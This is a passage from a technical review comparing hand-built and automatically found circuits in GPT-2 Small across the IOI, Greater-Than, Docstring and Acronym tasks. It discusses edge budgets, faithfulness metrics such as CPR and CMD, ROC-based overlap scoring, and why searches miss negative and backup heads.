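| Docstring | 37 edges | 24 edges | 13 |
| Acronym | – | 8 heads | – |

The most likely cause is the edges inside each head. Conmy and colleagues treated a head's query, key and value as separate nodes, so each needs an edge to the head's output. These are the 432 extra edges in their count for the full GPT-2 Small model. The Docstring model has 1,377 edges, including 96 of this kind, three for each of its 32 heads.

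The IOI circuit has 26 heads, and three internal links per head gives 78, exactly the difference between the two counts. The Greater-Than difference would match nine heads. The Docstring difference is 13, which is not a multiple of three, but that circuit's list of edges uses only some of each head's inputs. Its six remaining heads have 18 inputs, so 13 links would account for the difference if five of those inputs receive nothing. On this reading, the two sets of counts describe the same connections, and the internal links should be subtracted before comparing them. Other discrepancies are harder to trace. For example, Conmy and colleagues give the Docstring circuit 37 edges in one place and 39 in another.

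Geng and colleagues use edges where they can because a list of nodes cannot distinguish two circuits that have the same components but different wiring. They kept the Acronym circuit as the eight heads that García-Carrasco and colleagues published, and they warn that a head in one task is not interchangeable with an edge in another. A search over heads can vary much less than a search over edges. Thirty runs of EAP-IG produced 30 different circuits on IOI but only four on Acronym.

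### One budget or every size

The simplest way to make a fair comparison is to give every circuit the same size budget, usually the size of the hand-built one. Geng and colleagues did this exactly, and all 1,680 circuits in their comparison of searches have the same size as the reference circuit for their task. Each search needed its own method of cutting:

- For EAP and EAP-IG, they ranked the edges by absolute score and kept the highest.
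- For ACDC, they replayed its deletions in order and stopped when the circuit first reached the required size.
- For the learned mask, they kept the edges with the highest mask values.

This can produce a circuit of a different size from the one the search would have returned. For example, if the replay stops before ACDC would have, the circuit may still contain edges that ACDC would have deleted.

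The alternative is to build circuits of many sizes and plot faithfulness against size. A hand-built circuit is a single point on this plot, while a search produces a curve. One can then compare the two methods' faithfulness at the same size, or find how many edges the search needs to match the hand-built circuit's faithfulness. Khadka took the second approach, but with a fixed faithfulness target of 0.9 instead of a hand-built circuit's score.

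The CPR and CMD scores of Mueller and colleagues rank searches by their whole curves. CPR is the area under the curve of normalised faithfulness, and CMD is the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* gives the ten sizes at which the benchmark measures the curve, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%, and joins the points with straight lines:

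CPR ≈ Σ ½ · (fᵢ + fᵢ₊₁) · (kᵢ₊₁ − kᵢ)

Here kᵢ is the share of edges in the i-th circuit and fᵢ is its faithfulness. Replacing each f with |1 − f| gives CMD.

Three invented searches show how the two measures differ. All of them match the model perfectly once they keep at least half the edges.

| Search | f below half the edges | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
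| C | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A ranks first under CPR because its circuits do the task better than the model does. B ranks first under CMD because its circuits are closest to the model, and A ties with C. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding parts that make the model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including what it does badly. If no circuit on the curve outperforms the model, both metrics give the same ranking, because CPR then equals 1 − CMD.

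For a single curve, CPR cannot exceed 1 + CMD, because faithfulness above 1 adds the same area to both. The hybrid method in the 2025 shared task had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, so the two scores must come from different circuits. Nikankin and colleagues explain that the benchmark ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR, which leaves harmful edges until last, and by their absolute scores for CMD. A method can therefore do well on both measures without finding a single circuit that does.

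Large circuits account for most of both areas, so neither measure shows much about how a search performs at the size of the hand-built IOI circuit, which has only 3% of the model's edges.

CMD also treats overshooting and undershooting alike, as *Query Circuits* (2025) points out. That paper, which studies circuits for single prompts, caps the distance from the model that CMD adds up and reverses it so that a higher score is better. It reports this score separately for each circuit size, which keeps the performance of small circuits visible.

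The benchmark also compares circuits that keep whole components with circuits that keep only some of a component's neurons. It uses a weighted edge count for this, in which an edge counts for less if the circuit keeps only part of the component it comes from.

### What a shared budget hides

A budget counts every selected edge, including those that do nothing. On subject-verb agreement, for example, EAP selected edges out of heads without inputs. Under resample ablation, such an edge carries the same signal as an ablated one. Conmy and colleagues removed such edges from an IOI circuit and noted that its output did not change. Under mean ablation, the edge might still affect the output, because a head that receives average inputs doesn't necessarily produce its average output.

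Some selection rules prevent this waste. The solver that Nikankin and colleagues used requires every selected component to have at least one edge in and one edge out, except at the two ends of the graph. Geng and colleagues simply took the highest-scoring edges for EAP and EAP-IG, which doesn't guarantee these connections. Two circuits with 963 edges each may therefore have different numbers of working edges, and the comparison may understate what a search could do with a better selection rule.

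The budget also depends on how researchers defined the hand-built circuit. Most of the 780 edges in the IOI budget are MLP connections that Conmy and colleagues added because nobody knew which ones mattered. An automated search can choose whichever 780 edges improve its score, so the comparison favors the search even though both circuits are the same size.

The budget is also tighter on some tasks than on others. On Greater-Than, one ACDC run by Conmy and colleagues returned 68 edges, all of them already in Hanna and colleagues' hand-built circuit, which has 262 by the same count. Khadka's ACDC circuits for Greater-Than and IOI were also far smaller than the hand-built ones. At the hand-built circuits' sizes, several searches probably have more edges than they need, which would make good and mediocre searches look alike. Docstring's budget of 24 edges is too small, since even the hand-built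 circuit gives the full model's answer on only about a third of the prompts. Comparing the searches at half and twice the reference size would show whether their ranking depends on the budget.

Even when all the edges in a circuit contribute, the number of edges is a poor measure of how much a person has to understand. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025), which selected circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, notes that larger ones are generally more faithful but harder to interpret. That is a reasonable rule for circuits from the same search, but it can fail when the circuits come from different methods. In the hand-built IOI circuit, one sentence about S-inhibition heads and name movers covers 52 edges, because the heads in each class do similar things. A single edge from an MLP, however, can need a lot of explanation, because it carries the combined output of thousands of neurons.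 *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* notes that heads and MLPs are much larger units than the neurons it studies.

Conmy and colleagues used ACDC to find an IOI circuit with 443 edges, less than half the 1,041 they counted in the hand-built one. The ACDC circuit included negative name movers and previous token heads, but also many heads that Wang and colleagues had not described, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The smaller circuit would take more work to explain, because someone would still have to find out what those heads do.

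## At equal size, which kind of circuit is more faithful?

When Geng and colleagues cut automatically found circuits to the same size as the hand-built ones, neither kind was more faithful on every task. The hand-built circuit scored higher than a search's average result in 11 of 16 pairings of task and search, once by more than 50 percentage points. But the best search on each task scored within about three points of the hand-built circuit, and it scored higher on two of the four tasks. Two older comparisons, by Conmy and colleagues and by Hsu and colleagues, cover fewer searches but use stricter measures.

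### Three comparisons

| | Conmy and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Parts of a circuit | Edges | Heads | Edges, or heads for Acronym |
| Tasks | Docstring | IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring | IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring, Acronym |
| Searches | ACDC | CD-T, EAP | EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC, learned mask |
| Match in size | Close in one case | Same number of heads | Exact |
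| Replacement value | Another prompt | Mean over corrupted prompts | Another prompt |
| Measure | KL divergence, logit difference | Normalised score | Answer agreement, or valid end years for Greater-Than |

Conmy and colleagues measured how well the hand-built circuits reproduce the model, but they tabulated the scores of hand-built and ACDC circuits side by side only for Docstring. Their tables for subnetwork probing and for HISP, which ranks heads and other components by gradients, show how closely each method's choice of components matches the researchers' choice, but not which circuit is more faithful.

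Hsu and colleagues ranked the attention heads by importance, once with CD-T and once with EAP, then measured faithfulness as they added heads to an empty circuit from the top of each list. On all three tasks, the hand-built circuit was more faithful than the circuit of the same size from either ranking. But the comparison puts both search methods at a disadvantage. EAP was designed to select edges, and here it could select only whole heads. The CD-T ranking was taken before the method's pruning step, so the comparison doesn't test the circuits that the complete method would return.

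Geng and colleagues ran each search 30 times per task. Each run used 100 new prompts, which were the same for every search. They then tested every circuit on another 100 prompts that no search had used. For each test prompt, they replaced the signals outside the circuit with those from three other prompts in turn and averaged the results. The figures below are percentages, and each search's figure is an average over the different circuits its 30 runs found.

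| Task | Size | Hand-built | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 963 edges | 99.00 | 90.47 | 98.07 | 94.72 | 85.58 |
| Greater-Than | 235 edges | 99.67 | 95.79 | 99.70 | 98.69 | 99.79 |
| Docstring | 24 edges | 34.00 | 27.93 | 34.50 | 35.99 | 37.19 |
| Acronym | 8 heads | 87.67 | 84.26 | 83.00 | 85.50 | 33.12 |

Faithfulness depends more on which search method is used than on whether a person or an algorithm built the circuit. The learned mask has the best score on Greater-Than and Docstring but the worst on IOI and Acronym, so a researcher who chose it for its Docstring result would get a useless Acronym circuit. EAP scores below the hand-built circuit on all four tasks. EAP-IG is the most consistent search method. It scores within a point of the hand-built circuit on three tasks and 4.7 points below it on Acronym, so using it on all four would sacrifice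 little faithfulness by this measure.

### IOI: the size of the lead depends on the measure

Each IOI circuit was tested 300 times, with three replacements for each of 100 prompts. The hand-built circuit disagreed with the model in three tests, compared with an average of about 6 for EAP-IG, 16 for ACDC, 29 for EAP and 43 for the learned mask.

Answer agreement is a lenient measure on this task. GPT-2 Small nearly always scores the right name above the other, so a circuit that does the same counts as agreeing, whether the margin is 0.1 logits or 15. Geng and colleagues also used only one order of the two names, so a circuit that always chose the name in one position would get every prompt right. They call this order ABBA, which usually means that the repeated name comes second. Miller and colleagues had found that the hand-built circuit scored lower on ABBA prompts, so using that order probably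 did not help the circuit.

EAP-IG appears to trail the hand-built circuit by roughly 20 points in logit difference, although it trails by only one point in answer agreement. Conmy and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.24 for the hand-built circuit and 4.11 for the full model, so the circuit recovered 79%. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG circuits of up to at least 1,000 edges, and those found by searching with logit difference levelled off at about 60%. Both studies filled the missing edges with values from corrupted prompts. They used different sentences, but their percentages should still be roughly comparable because both kinds of corrupted prompt leave the two names about equally likely.

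The ranking changes again when faithfulness is measured by KL divergence, where lower is better. The hand-built circuit scored 0.44 in Conmy and colleagues' test. In the 2024 comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues, Edge Pruning scored 0.25 or less with about 15% more edges than the hand-built circuit, while ACDC and EAP scored worse than 0.44. Bhaskar and colleagues tested on 30 sentence templates, and Conmy and colleagues on only one. A single template is probably easier to match, which makes Edge Pruning's result more impressive and ACDC's less bad. Edge Pruning's result is the best evidence so far that an automatic search can find a more faithful IOI circuit than people can, but nobody in these studies ran both circuits through the same test. The learned mask that Geng and colleagues used is related to Edge Pruning but is a different method.

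Hsu and colleagues report that the hand-built IOI circuit outperformed CD-T and EAP circuits of the same size, but it is not obvious what they mean by "outperformed". Their normalised score can exceed 1, and above 1 a higher score means a worse match. They treat 1 as the goal when they compare CD-T with EAP, but they say only that the hand-built circuits did better.

The list that Hsu and colleagues give for the hand-built IOI circuit also has the correct number of heads, 26, but includes head 11.0 in place of the negative head 11.10. This may be a misprint. If they tested the circuit as printed, it lacked one of the two heads that lower the correct name's score, which would probably have raised its result. Their IOI comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the one by Geng and colleagues.

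### Greater-Than: close to a tie

The hand-built Greater-Than circuit failed one of Geng and colleagues' 300 tests. On average, the circuits found by EAP-IG and the learned mask each failed slightly less than one, those found by ACDC about four, and those found by EAP about 13. EAP-IG and the learned mask beat the hand-built circuit by 0.03 and 0.12 percentage points, differences too small to be meaningful.

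This task also uses a different measure from the others. A circuit passes if its predicted end year is later than the start year, whatever the full model predicted. A circuit that answered "99" to every prompt would score 100% without comparing any numbers. These scores therefore show that the circuits give correct answers, but not that they reproduce the model's predictions.

Hsu and colleagues used a more informative measure, the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. They compared eight heads from the hand-built circuit with their CD-T circuit, which also has eight heads (5.5% of GPT-2 Small's 144). They kept all the MLPs in both circuits.

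| Greater-Than circuit | Heads | Probability difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 144 | 0.817 | 99.2% |
| Hand-built heads, all MLPs | 8 | 0.768 | 98.9% |
| CD-T heads, all MLPs | 8 | 0.761 | 98.1% |
| Hand-built circuit, most MLPs ablated | 8 | 0.727 | – |

The hand-built heads recover 94% of the model's probability difference and CD-T's heads recover 93%, which is a tie with only 100 test prompts. Keeping every MLP mattered more than which set of heads was used, since the hand-built circuit scores 0.727 without most of the MLPs. This makes sense because, in this task, the MLPs compare the numbers and the heads mostly pass along the start year. Comparing only the heads therefore leaves out the MLPs, where a person's choices and an algorithm's might differ most.

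The figures for the full model and for the circuit without most MLPs match those Hanna and colleagues published in 2023, so Hsu and colleagues may have copied them instead of measuring them on their own prompts. Copying them would not affect the comparison between the two sets of heads.

### Docstring: good heads, too few connections

Conmy and colleagues measured both hand-built versions of the Docstring circuit and three circuits that ACDC found with different settings. A more faithful circuit has a lower KL divergence and a logit difference closer to the full model's 0.48.

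| Docstring circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hand-built, described connections only | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Hand-built, eight whole heads | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC, logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The hand-built circuit with 37 edges and the automatically found one with 34 are the only pair of nearly equal size. The hand-built one is slightly better on both measures, but it has three more edges, and the scores are rounded. Neither matches the model well, since on average the model slightly favours the correct argument and both circuits clearly favour a wrong one.

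ACDC does better when its circuit is slightly larger. With 98 edges, its circuit for this task is more faithful on both measures than the eight whole heads that Heimersheim and Janiak tested. It is also smaller, even if one counts only the edges of those heads that can affect the answer, of which there are at most 126. ACDC searched for a high logit difference in this run, which could have produced a circuit that overshoots on that measure and does badly on others, but its better KL divergence suggests that this did not happen.

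At 24 edges, three of the four searches that Geng and colleagues ran also beat the hand-built circuit. The best search's circuit agreed with the model 37% of the time, compared with 34% for the hand-built circuit and about 17% for guessing. These are the searches' clearest wins in the comparison, but every circuit fails on most prompts in this task.

The hand-built circuit is also at its weakest in this comparison, for reasons that have little to do with the researchers' findings. Heimersheim and Janiak had no software for testing individual connections. They also knew that their account left out three useful heads, so a search that beats their list of edges has beaten an outline they considered incomplete.

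Hsu and colleagues gave the heads in each circuit all their connections, replaced the rest with means, and kept only prompts that the model gets right. The eight hand-built heads recovered 79% of the model's logit difference (2.88 of 3.66), the CD-T circuit 88% (3.24), and the hand-built circuit with the three extra heads 96% (3.52). A straight line between the two hand-built circuits gives 3.10 at nine heads and 3.31 at ten. The CD-T circuit is just below that line if it has ten heads, as Hsu and colleagues count, but above it if it has nine, which is possible because their list names head 1.4 twice. These figures therefore don't settle their claim that the hand-built circuit is more faithful at equal size.

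Miller and colleagues found that this circuit scores better under mean ablation than under resampling, so we can't attribute the whole difference between these good scores and the poor ones above to the missing connections. But Conmy and colleagues tested both hand-built versions with the same kind of ablation, and the eight whole heads did better than the 37 described edges. Heimersheim and Janiak seem to have found most of the right heads but described too few of the connections between them, and an algorithm that scores every edge has an advantage in finding those.

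### Acronym: the searches agree, except for one

On Acronym, a circuit predicts three letters per prompt, each with the correct earlier letters already in place. The hand-built circuit matched the model on 789 of 900 predictions (87.7%). ACDC came closest, 2.2 percentage points behind, followed by EAP and EAP-IG.

Geng and colleagues randomly swapped one of the hand-built circuit's eight heads for a head outside it, and agreement fell from 87.67% to 79.29% on average. That drop is larger than the two-to-five-point gap between the hand-built circuit and the circuits these three searches found.

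The learned mask did much worse, at 33%. Even hand-built circuits in which Geng and colleagues had replaced half the heads at random averaged 49%. The learned mask also returned a different circuit on each of its 30 runs, while each of the other searches returned between four and six different circuits in total. The more likely cause is the set-up rather than a lack of time, since every run completed the maximum of 300 training updates. Geng and colleagues used one learning rate and one size penalty, then took the eight heads with the highest mask values, although the training had not aimed at a circuit of eight heads. They had also adapted the method from edges to heads for this task alone. Adjusting the settings for Acronym would probably produce a much better circuit, so the 55-point gap is weak evidence about learned masks in general.

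The hand-built circuit's lead isn't due purely to human insight either. García-Carrasco and colleagues had already selected its heads by logit difference, a score much like the one used to judge the searches, and the size of their circuit became the budget.

### Comparisons with random circuits

A circuit can reach a decent score by luck, or because almost any circuit of that size would. Hsu and colleagues checked for this in the circuits CD-T finds, using a test from Claudia Shi and colleagues that measures how often a circuit is more faithful than one made of randomly chosen nodes. They repeated the random draw ten times, and also gradually enlarged the random circuits to see how much bigger one has to be to match the faithfulness of a CD-T circuit.

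| Task | Size of the CD-T circuit | Random circuits that it still beat |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.4% of nodes | Up to about 60% of the model |
| Greater-Than | 5.5% | Up to about 60% |
| Docstring | 31.3% | Up to 80% |

Here, "beat" means the CD-T circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of the random ones. The paper's abstract describes the circuits as "80% more faithful than random circuits", a different and much larger claim.

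The result rules out luck, but comparison with random circuits is a weak test. A task like IOI needs several heads that work together, and even a large random circuit usually lacks some of them. A random 60% of the nodes in GPT-2 Small contains all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads less than 3% of the time. Any circuit with the main parts should pass, including the hand-built ones, so this test is too coarse to distinguish a good circuit from a slightly better one.

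Geng and colleagues' random swaps allow a finer comparison because they start from a working circuit. On IOI, the hand-built circuit fell to 94.7% agreement when they replaced 48 of its 963 edges at random, and to 87.0% when they replaced 96. EAP's average of 90.5% is between these two scores, and the learned mask's 85.6% is slightly below the second. EAP-IG's 98.1% corresponds to fewer than 48 random replacements. This comparison only helps interpret the scores, since an EAP circuit may differ from the hand-built one in many more edges that matter less.

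### How large a gap has to be

A test on 100 prompts has a standard error of at most √(p(1 − p)/100), where p is the true score. This comes to 1.0 percentage point for the hand-built circuit on IOI, 0.6 on Greater-Than, 3.3 on Acronym and 4.7 on Docstring. The three replacements per prompt may lower these figures somewhat. Averaging over 30 circuits does not remove the uncertainty, because all 30 are tested on the same 100 prompts.

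By this standard, none of the five cases where an automatically found circuit scores higher than the hand-built one is convincing. The largest lead, 3.2 points for the learned mask on Docstring, is less than one standard error. The hand-built circuit's leads over EAP-IG on IOI and over EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC on Acronym are also too small to count. The hand-built circuit is clearly more faithful than EAP and the learned mask on IOI, and than the learned mask on Acronym. Its 4.3-point lead over ACDC on IOI is probably real too. All the circuits were tested on the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could detect smaller differences than these rough limits suggest.

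Some of the searches might have done better if they had been run differently. Geng and colleagues stopped every run after 30 minutes, which was probably too short for ACDC on IOI. That search had taken Bhaskar and colleagues about five hours with twice as many examples. Geng and colleagues also chose edges for EAP and EAP-IG by absolute score alone rather than greedily from the output, which may have made the resulting circuits less faithful. These choices make sense for a study that needed 1,680 circuits, but they make its figures a lower limit on what the searches can do.

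Using averages also puts the searches at a disadvantage. Researchers revised each hand-built circuit until it satisfied them, but the table compares it with the typical, unrevised output of a search. In practice, a researcher could run EAP-IG 30 times and keep the best circuit, given a score that can identify it. On Acronym, the average may not even describe a typical run, because it counts each different circuit once, however many runs produced it. Still, using the average avoids the opposite error of comparing the hand-built circuit with the luckiest of 30 runs.

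The hand-built circuit also set the size of all the others. Its makers stopped where their explanation seemed complete, so the comparison uses a size that suits their circuit. No hand-built IOI circuit is as small as the one Khadka found with ACDC. The closest is the 13-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, which would still have several hundred edges if its MLP connections were added in the same way.

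The tasks date from 2022 to 2024, and the models are GPT-2 Small and a four-layer transformer without MLPs. Researchers chose these tasks because a person could work out the answer, which favours hand-built circuits. They also used some of them to develop the searches. Conmy and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues tested their methods on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, and Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on IOI and Greater-Than. None of these groups tested their methods on Acronym, where the hand-built circuit scored higher than the circuits from all four searches that Geng and colleagues ran. A two-point lead on one task is only weak evidence that the searches do worse on tasks their designers had not seen.

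## Do automated searches find the same components as people did?

Two circuits can be equally faithful but consist of different parts, so the early papers on automated search also compared the parts. They used a hand-built circuit as the reference and counted how much of it a search returned. By this standard, searches recover most of the heads that push the model towards the right answer. They tend to miss the negative heads, which push against it, and the backup heads, which take over when others fail.

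### Scoring a search against an answer key

The score combines two rates:

true positive rate = edges returned that are in the key / all edges in the key

false positive rate = edges returned that are not in the key / all edges outside the key

Suppose a model has ten edges and the hand-built circuit contains a, b, c and d. A search ranks the edges, from most to least important, as a, b, e, c, f, g, d, h, i, j. Keeping more of the list raises both rates:

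| Edges kept | In the key | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a, b | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | a, b, c | 75% | 17% |
| 7 | a, b, c, d | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | a, b, c, d | 100% | 100% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the first rate against the second at every cut-off. The area under it is 0.83 here, which is the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the key ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

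ACDC returns a set of edges rather than a ranking, so Conmy and colleagues ran it at many thresholds and plotted one point per circuit. They drew the curve between points pessimistically, keeping the true positive rate at the lower value until the next point. If the search above had returned only the circuits with two, seven and ten edges, the area under its curve would fall from 0.83 to 0.75.

A search with a large area can also return many wrong edges, because most of a model's edges are outside the key. The IOI key has 1,041 of GPT-2 Small's 32,923 edges. A search with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would return about 940 correct edges and 1,600 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of returned edges that are in the key, would be 37%. Hanna and colleagues plotted precision in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* and found that EAP-IG recovered the Greater-Than circuit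 better than EAP did, while the two were about equally good at recovering IOI edges.

### What the searches recovered

The best-known result is ACDC's 68-edge circuit for Greater-Than. All 68 edges are also in the hand-built circuit, and they cover all five of its component types. But a type counts as covered if the search finds just one component of that type, and the 68 edges are only 26% of the 262 in the hand-built circuit.

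That run was also a good result from a search setup that did poorly overall. Conmy and colleagues obtained it by searching with the task's own measure, the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. Across all thresholds, ACDC with that measure had an area under the curve of 0.46. The pessimistic way the curve was drawn may explain part of the low figure, but with KL divergence the area was 0.85.

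The areas for edges on three tasks were:

| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP | ACDC, task's own measure | ACDC, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Every column uses KL divergence. The first three replace activations with ones from corrupted prompts, and the last replaces them with zeros. ACDC leads in the first three, but its lead depends on the settings. When the methods used logit difference on IOI, HISP scored 0.84 and ACDC 0.59.

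On IOI, one ACDC run returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. Conmy and colleagues report that these nine are enough to do the task. Their appendix is inconsistent about which classes the nine come from, as it includes previous token heads in one place and lists them as missing in another.

The Docstring results show that when a search and a person disagree, it can be hard to tell which is right. ACDC's 34-edge circuit included five of the eight heads in the hand-built circuit. It left out heads 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, and it added head 1.0. Heimersheim and Janiak had found that head 1.0 improved the circuit's accuracy but had not explained its role, and ACDC showed where it connects. Head 1.2 plays a supporting part, and ACDC found it at a lower threshold. Conmy and colleagues consider heads 0.2 and 0.4 irrelevant on these prompts. But 0.2 is probably the previous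 token head that Heimersheim and Janiak needed a separate experiment to find, and a search that uses the same prompts cannot detect it either.

Later searches scored higher. Hsu and colleagues reported that CD-T recovered attention heads with an average area under the ROC curve of 97%. ACDC averaged 91% on nodes across three tasks in the 2023 tests, but those nodes included MLPs and separate query, key and value inputs, so the two averages are only roughly comparable. Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated Edge Pruning mainly on faithfulness and reported its overlap with hand-built circuits in an appendix.

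### Why negative heads go missing

If a search is scored on keeping the logit difference high, keeping a head that lowers it worsens the score. Removing an edge from one of these negative heads raises the logit difference, so ACDC deletes the edge at any threshold. Conmy and colleagues never recovered the negative name movers this way.

KL divergence should be better at finding negative heads, because losing one makes the circuit more confident than the model, and that counts as an error. It did help, but only at very low thresholds. The circuit that contained both negative heads had 443 edges and many undescribed heads, so someone who did not already know about negative heads would have had to pick them out from among the others.

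### Backup heads and logic gates

ACDC misses backup heads for another reason. It tests edges into the output from the last layer backwards, and within a layer from the highest-numbered head down. This means it reaches six of the eight backup name movers before any of the three name movers. The name movers are still working when it tests those six, so the six look unnecessary.

Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer to isolate this problem. Its two heads always output 1, and its MLP computes

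1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where x and y are the heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if either head is on and 0 if both are off, which makes the MLP an OR gate. ACDC recovered one of the two heads. HISP recovered neither, and subnetwork probing recovered one along with some unnecessary nodes.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extended this idea to three kinds of gate. They also distinguished searches that corrupt signals in a clean run, as most do, from searches that restore signals in a corrupted run. For a gate with two inputs, the methods behave as follows:

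| Gate | Corrupt one input | Restore one input | Inputs that ACDC or a learned mask finds by corrupting | Inputs that EAP finds by corrupting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both) | Output lost | No change | Both | Both |
| OR (needs either) | No change | Output restored | One | Neither |
| ADDER (sums them) | Part lost | Part restored | Both | Both |

The last column covers only plain EAP, since EAP-IG can detect some redundant edges.

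An OR gate needs only one active input, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit should leave out backup components unless the circuit must also be complete.

Chen and colleagues looked for these gates in GPT-2 Small by running both a corrupting search and a restoring search on IOI. They labelled an edge AND if only the corrupting search found it, OR if only the restoring search found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same node. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing one AND edge did about as much harm as removing two, and removing two ADDER edges did much more harm than removing one.

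They then matched the components in ACDC's circuits to Wang and colleagues' classes. The inputs to each OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. One would expect this if OR gates connect heads to their backups.

Chen and colleagues found that combining the two directions gave more complete circuits. They compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges from each method, and removing a combined circuit from the model damaged performance more than removing an ordinary one of the same size. The difference was largest for EAP, which misses OR gates entirely. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones, so a faithfulness score alone would not have shown the improvement.

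The labels depend on the two searches returning similar numbers of edges. If one returns many more, some ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND or OR. The three gates also don't explain why the negative heads are missing, since those heads have their own effect in the intact model.

### High overlap can come with low faithfulness

Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced EAP and supported it by showing that its circuits shared many components with hand-built ones. Hanna and colleagues tested the faithfulness of such circuits by taking, for each of two tasks, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-built circuit's nodes. Faithfulness was 51% on Greater-Than and 0% on IOI, where the circuit did no better than the model run on corrupted prompts.

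A circuit can contain the right heads but lack the connections that supply them. For subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG with a reference circuit built from exact patching scores. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the reference than EAP-IG's did, in both nodes and edges, but it was far less faithful. The likely cause is that EAP's circuit lacks one edge, from the input to the first MLP. An overlap score counts that edge the same as any other, although the circuit fails without it.

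Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits across nine tasks, using the smallest circuit they had found for each task with a faithfulness of at least 85%. For each pair of circuits, they measured the shared nodes as a fraction of all the nodes in either circuit, then ran each circuit on the other's task. Node overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness on the other task (0.86). But much of that correlation came from pairs that shared almost no nodes and failed on each other's tasks, and from nearly identical pairs that succeeded.

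Moderate overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether each would work on the other's task. The circuits for two variants of Greater-Than had an overlap of 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task. The circuits for naming a country from its capital and for naming a word's category had a similar overlap, 0.58, but the category circuit was 61% faithful on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit was 20% faithful on the category task. The category circuit was much larger than most, which probably helped it. Measuring the share of one circuit contained in the other accounts for such differences in size, but it overestimated the similarity of other pairs.

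### When the answer key is at fault

A low overlap score may also mean that the hand-built circuit used as the reference is wrong. Conmy and colleagues warn that researchers have probably included unnecessary edges in these circuits and missed important ones. In the IOI circuit, for example, 780 of the 1,041 edges are MLP connections added as a block, and a search that correctly leaves out a useless one gets a lower score.

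Compiled models seem to avoid this problem. Tracr is a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the algorithm in advance. Conmy and colleagues used two such models. One, X-Proportion, is the toy transformer described earlier that computes the share of x's so far, and the other reverses a list. The searches did poorly on both when they used signals from corrupted inputs:

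| Compiled model | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP | ACDC, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Reverse | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Miller and colleagues traced the failure to the key. X-Proportion has an edge that carries only the characters' positions, and the circuit needs it under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. The key listed the edges needed under zero ablation, but the searches used or approximated resample ablation. When they replaced the key with the edges needed under resample ablation, all three searches recovered those edges perfectly. The same was true of the list-reversing model.

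This is strong evidence that the key matters, but Miller and colleagues also changed subnetwork probing and HISP to score edges instead of nodes, which may have contributed to their perfect results. Conmy and colleagues say they scrambled the position signals in the corrupted inputs so that position-only components would count. If they did this in the runs above, the mismatch cannot fully explain the low scores.

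Even when a model's program is known, there is no single correct list of edges, because the list depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. The same question arises for head 0.2 in the docstring task, which the model learned from data.

### Do different edges mean different mechanisms?

Using a hand-built circuit as the answer key also assumes that there is only one circuit to find. Méloux and colleagues cast doubt on this in 2025. They studied networks small enough to list every candidate circuit and found many different ones that reproduced the same behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues later tested the assumption in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

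Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and then has to predict the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with random ones. The researchers varied only how common the words were, with four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

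The circuits looked specialised, but those from different bands overlapped almost as much as those from the same band. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined edges, and circuits from the same band shared 39%. In the smallest model, the figures were 76% and 80%. The difference between bands was statistically reliable in every model but small compared with the variation between repeated searches. Only 15% of all the edges found in the largest model appeared under every condition.

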